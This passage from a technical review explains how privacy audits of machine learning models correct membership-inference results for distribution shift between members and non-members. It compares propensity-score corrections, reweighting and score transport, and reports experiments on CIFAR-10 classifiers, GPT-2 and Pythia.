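To compare the two corrections, suppose that 900 examples have a propensity of 0.5 and another 100 have a propensity of 0.8. An attack guesses 765 of the first group and 95 of the second correctly, for a total of 860. Without a correction, the auditor would report ε ≥ 1.66. The global correction subtracts 1.39 from this bound and leaves 0.28. The pointwise correction for pure DP discards about 12 of the 95 correct guesses in the second group and certifies about 1.57. This is almost the same as the bound from the 900 examples with a propensity of 0.5 alone, so including the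 other 100 has little effect.

The rule for whole curves is harsher and would keep only about 24 of those 95 correct guesses. A discarded guess still counts toward the total, so it lowers the bound just as a mistake would. An auditor using this rule should abstain on examples with extreme propensities. Cebere and colleagues therefore rank guesses by the attack's confidence multiplied by b(x) and make only the top-ranked ones.

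### Estimating the propensity scores

Nobody knows the true propensities, so the auditor estimates them by training a classifier to tell members from non-members without using the audited model. Cebere and colleagues convert each text or image into an embedding, a list of numbers, with a separate, publicly available model. They then fit up to six kinds of classifier, from logistic regression to random forests, and adjust the outputs to behave like probabilities, so that about 70 percent of examples with a score of 0.7 should be members. Each example gets its score from a classifier that was not trained on it.

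The classifier must not use the audited model's losses or internal representations. Otherwise, it would detect memorization, and the correction would remove the leak the auditor wants to measure.

The bound is valid as long as no estimated propensity score is closer to 0.5 than the true propensity. Suppose an example's true propensity is 0.8. If the auditor estimates 0.9, the correction allows for 2.20 of evidence from the content instead of 1.39, so the bound is looser but still valid. If the auditor estimates 0.7, the correction allows for only 0.85, and the audit wrongly attributes the remaining 0.54 to the model, which can make the bound invalid.

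A weak classifier tends to give scores too close to 0.5, and embeddings can make this worse because they discard detail. In the LAION-MI benchmark, captions that contained a rare non-breaking space were almost certain to be members. Captions with and without that character may have almost the same embedding, so a classifier would give both a score near the group's average, which is far too moderate for the captions that contain it.

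To allow for sampling error, Cebere and colleagues resample the classifier's training data 600 times, refit the classifier each time and recompute the bound. They report the value that 97.5 percent of the recomputed bounds exceed. The audit's test adds another 2.5 percent risk of error, so the target for the whole procedure is 95 percent confidence. This guarantee holds only approximately, for large samples, and under mathematical conditions that they describe as impossible to verify in practice. It also covers only the variation between samples. All 600 classifiers use the same embedding, so they would all miss any difference between members and non-members that the embedding doesn't capture.

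A skeptic can refute a set of propensity scores with the same test that the auditor uses on the model. Suppose an auditor publishes scores that are all 0.6 or 0.4, and a skeptic builds a better classifier that guesses 750 of 1,000 memberships correctly without consulting the model. With ε set to 0, the pure DP rule keeps five-sixths of the correct guesses, or about 625. If the published scores were right, we would expect at most 500 guesses to be both correct and kept, and 625 is far too many to be due to chance.

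A skeptic can refute the scores by finding a better classifier, but failing to find one doesn't prove the scores correct, because one might still exist. Cebere and colleagues recommend publishing the propensity models and the audit data so that others can test the scores. They also recommend reporting the bound for several kinds of classifier and embedding.

### A test with a known answer

The first experiment uses a simple algorithm whose privacy Cebere and colleagues could calculate exactly. They flipped a coin to decide whether to include each of 20,000 artificial records, then published the sum of the included records with Gaussian noise added. Including a record changes its own coordinate of the sum by 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.5, so the true μ is 2/3.

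They then gave some records an extra feature that hinted at membership. At shift level λ, a fraction λ/4 of the records had a hint, which was right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−λ)). At λ = 2, for example, half the records had a hint that was right 88 percent of the time. The coin flips and the published sum stayed the same at every level, so any increase in measured leakage had to come from the hints.

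The uncorrected bound rose with the shift and eventually passed 2/3, which made it false. Both corrected bounds stayed below 2/3 at every level. The global correction quickly lost power as the shift grew. By the formula for Gaussian DP, adding the algorithm's own leakage at λ = 2 raises the total only from μ_DS = 2.36 to 2.45, so an audit would have to measure the total almost perfectly to detect the difference. The pointwise correction remained informative under moderate shifts but weakened under the strongest ones.

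This experiment confirms that the corrections work when the difference between the groups is simple. It provides much less evidence about estimating propensities for images or text, where the auditor does not know which features matter.

### Bounds for image classifiers and GPT-2

For CIFAR-10, Cebere and colleagues needed synthetic non-members that resembled real images more closely than PANORAMIA's did. They generated 104,000 images with a diffusion model, removed 1,083 that clearly showed the wrong kind of object, and selected 50,000 that matched the variety and difficulty of the real ones. Classifiers could still partly distinguish the selected images from real ones, with AUCs of about 0.64 to 0.68. The rule for whole curves would keep 55 to 70 percent of guesses on these images, depending on the classifier.

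The audited models were four versions of a Wide ResNet, trained without DP for 100 epochs (passes over the training data). Each range in the table covers four kinds of propensity classifier.

| What they trained | Trainable parameters | Lower bound on μ |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer of a pretrained network | 20,490 | 0.029–0.083 |
| Larger final section of a pretrained network | 16.8 million | 0.587–0.652 |
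| Whole pretrained network | 66.9 million | 0.434–0.507 |
| Whole network from scratch | 66.9 million | 0.576–0.622 |

A bound of 0.6 is modest, since under Gaussian DP with μ = 0.6 an attacker could guess the result of a fair coin flip correctly at most 62 percent of the time. The ordering is plausible because a network that can adjust only its last layer has little capacity to memorize images. As a check, the researchers also ran the audit with real CIFAR-10 test images as non-members. After the first few epochs, these bounds were higher than the corrected ones, so the correction did not appear to exaggerate the leakage.

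The text experiment used GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters, fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. The members were 64-token passages from the training data, and a second copy of GPT-2-small generated the non-members. The table shows results at three points in one training run, with six kinds of propensity classifier.

| Epoch | Corrected bound on μ | Without correction |
|---|---|---|
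| 37 | 0.172–0.211 | 0.725 |
| 75 | 0.498–0.577 | 1.399 |
| 150 | 0.670–0.758 | 1.856 |

The uncorrected figures are two to four times as high as the corrected ones. The corrected bounds rise much more between checkpoints than they vary between classifiers. Cebere and colleagues attribute the rise to growing memorization, because the texts stayed the same and the model's predictions on new text became worse, a sign of overfitting.

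That is the most likely explanation, although the fixed texts do not prove it. A model trained for longer on real Wikipedia passages may also get better at recognizing the style of generated ones. If the propensity scores missed part of the difference in style between the two, the corrected bound could rise without more memorization.

Cebere and colleagues used separate data to choose the rule for making guesses and fixed the rule before the final evaluation. This avoids the selection bias that Dorseuil and colleagues found in many earlier audits.

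All of the nonzero bounds come from the simulated algorithm or from small models that the researchers trained themselves. GPT-2-small is tiny by current standards, and its 150 passes over the training data encourage far more memorization than the single pass typical of large language models. None of the experiments involves a commercial model. An outside auditor of such a model would need reliable lists of members and non-members, and often could not obtain the probabilities that loss-based attacks use. Cebere and colleagues warn that these attacks may give too weak a signal for a meaningful bound in heavily restricted deployments, regardless of the correction used.

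### Enron emails and Pythia

In one test, Cebere and colleagues audited Pythia, a model that other researchers had trained and released, using Enron emails as members and TREC spam messages as non-members. The corrected lower bound fell to zero.

The emails come from different organizations and cover different subjects, so their content nearly always reveals which collection each belongs to. If the typical propensity were 0.99, the rule for whole curves would keep only about 100 of 10,000 guesses. A stronger attack on Pythia would hardly help, because the correction would discard almost all of its correct guesses too.

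The result shows that the spam corpus is a poor comparison group, not that Pythia protects the Enron emails. An auditor would need non-member emails that could plausibly have come from Enron, ideally from the same threads, and those may not exist outside the training data.

### Reweighting the attack's results

*Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) uses propensity scores to correct measures of attack success such as the AUC. It estimates how much including an example in the training data changes the attack's score for that example, on average over the members. It does not derive a lower bound on ε or μ.

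Each example has two possible scores, one from a model that trained on it and one from a model that did not. The auditor sees only one of them. For a member, the missing score is the one it would have received as a non-member. The method estimates the average of these missing scores from the actual non-members, giving more weight to those that resemble members:

effect = (1/n₁) · [ Σ over members of Y − Σ over non-members of π(x)/(1 − π(x)) · Y ],

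where Y is the attack's score and n₁ is the number of members.

Suppose 80 of 100 members are old documents and 20 are new, while 20 of 100 non-members are old and 80 are new. The model has memorized nothing but gives every old document a score of 0.9 and every new one 0.5. The average score is 0.82 for members and 0.58 for non-members, which looks like leakage. An old document has a propensity of 0.8, so each old non-member gets a weight of 4, and each new one gets a weight of 0.25. The weighted average for non-members is also 0.82, so the apparent leakage disappears.

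Even and colleagues tested the method in settings where they also had a fair comparison group:

- They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on mostly clean images and used mostly noisy ones as non-members. The AUC of a simple loss attack was 0.72 before the correction and 0.63 after it, compared with 0.65 for matching non-members.
- They fine-tuned a Pythia model with 70 million parameters on titles of White House press statements from the Biden administration, with titles from the second Trump administration as non-members. The AUC exceeded 0.95 without the correction. With it, the AUC was close to the value of about 0.6 for Biden-era titles that the model had not seen.

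They also applied it to the released Pythia model with 12 billion parameters, using six collections in which filtering had made members and non-members differ. For research papers, medical papers and GitHub code, the correction removed most of the attack's apparent success. The groups differed less in the other three collections, so the correction had less effect.

The proof needs three things. The propensity scores must be accurate, every member must have a real chance of having been a non-member, and replacing one training example must barely change the model's losses on other examples. The last condition, called stability, is necessary because one training run produces all the scores, so one example's membership can affect another's score. With probability at least 1 − C · e^(−t), for some constant C, the error is at most of the order

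Δ + (1/η) · √(t/n) + √(n · t) · (α + β).

Here n is the number of examples, Δ is the average error in the weights, and every member's propensity is at most 1 − η. The quantities α and β limit how much replacing one training example can change the average loss on new data and the loss on any other training example. The third term grows with n unless α and β shrink faster than 1/√n. Theory guarantees that they do for some simple models, but for neural networks the guarantee requires additional conditions, such as stopping training early or fitting the training data almost perfectly.

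Under this formula, a non-member with a propensity of 0.99 gets a weight of 99, so a few unusual examples with extreme propensities can determine the result. An alternative estimator from Even and colleagues also predicts the non-member score from an example's features. It gives the right answer for large samples if either the propensity model or the score model is correct, but it still requires overlap.

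### Predicting the missing scores

*Shift-Aware Score Transport for Privacy Auditing Without Retraining*, by Yang, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), describes an audit meant to keep more of the evidence when members and non-members overlap poorly. The audit predicts the scores that matching non-members would have received, instead of discarding or reweighting guesses, and then runs a One-Run test with the predicted scores.

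The method first learns from the non-members how an example's embedding relates to its attack score. Suppose the known members are research papers from 2023 and the non-members are papers from 2026. One 2026 paper has a predicted score of −3.5 but an actual score of −3.2, which is 0.3 higher. If a 2023 paper's predicted score without being in the training data is −3.1, the method adds the same 0.3 and uses −2.8 as a simulated non-member score. A second version preserves the 2026 paper's percentile instead of the 0.3 difference, which allows the spread of scores to vary between kinds of paper.

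This step relies on the assumption that non-members with the same embedding have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they come from. When Yang and colleagues checked the assumption with real matching non-members, the scores were often higher than predicted. The method would then overstate the leakage, so they added a correction with four steps:

1. Find the direction in which the average embedding of the non-members differs from that of the members, and sort the non-members along it.
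2. Learn the relationship from the non-members farthest from the members, and predict the scores of those nearest to them. The real scores of the nearest ones are known, so the auditor can measure how much the prediction inflates the bound.
3. Repeat this with larger and smaller groups to see how the inflation grows with distance. Fit a line that should lie above 95 percent of the measured errors.
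4. Read off the error at the actual distance between non-members and members, and subtract it from the bound.

In the Zero-Run experiments, the corrected bounds usually stayed fairly close to those from matching non-members. For GPT-2 fine-tuned on papers from February 2023, with papers from February 2026 as non-members, the two corrections gave μ ≥ 1.37 and 1.39, compared with 1.49 for matching papers. For CIFAR-10 with strongly brightened images as non-members, the bound was 1.51 without correction and 0.42 with the percentile correction, compared with 0.76 for matching images. Both corrections became looser as the shift grew and often gave bounds near zero.

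These higher numbers come with a weaker guarantee. Yang and colleagues prove that the corrected bound is unlikely to exceed the bound that an audit with matching non-members would have given, but they do not compare it directly with the true μ. The proof also assumes that the error over the real gap between the groups is no larger than the errors measured over similar distances among the non-members. They call this a strong assumption that may be hard to verify.

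Even if all the assumptions hold, the final bound could exceed the true μ in up to 10 percent of audits. The line has a 5 percent risk of being too low, and Yang and colleagues allow another 2.5 percent for uncertainty in fitting it and 2.5 percent for the audit itself. They also recommend reporting the higher of the two versions' results, which increases the risk unless the auditor corrects for the choice.

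### What each method assumes

| Method | Result | Main assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-Run, global correction | Lower bound on ε or μ | Known limits on the propensities of nearly all examples | Valid at the stated confidence if the limits hold |
| Zero-Run, pointwise correction | Lower bound on ε or μ | No propensity estimate closer to 0.5 than the truth | Valid at the stated confidence if the estimates are exact or too extreme |
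| Reweighting | Estimate of the AUC and similar measures | Accurate propensities, overlap for every member, stable training | Approaches the true value as the sample grows |
| Score transport | Lower bound on μ | Same relationship between embeddings and scores in both groups, or errors no worse than those measured among non-members | Unlikely to exceed the bound from matching non-members |

The Zero-Run guarantee is the strongest because it remains valid when the auditor deliberately uses cautious estimates. Reweighting has no equivalent cautious choice, because errors in the weights can push the estimate up or down. Reweighting also needs a comparable non-member for every kind of member, whereas the pointwise Zero-Run correction can use whichever examples overlap.

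Score transport can give a positive bound where there is little or no overlap, but no method can do that reliably without further assumptions. For example, the program described earlier ignores its training data and answers "yes" for every book published before 2020 and "no" for every later one. The known members are all older books, and the known non-members are all newer. Because every non-member gets a "no", score transport predicts that older books would also get a "no" if they were not in the training data. Its correction finds no errors, because the prediction is right for every newer book. The audit would therefore report a large privacy loss for a program whose true ε is 0. A Zero-Run audit of the same books would find propensities of 0 and 1, so it would not certify any privacy loss.
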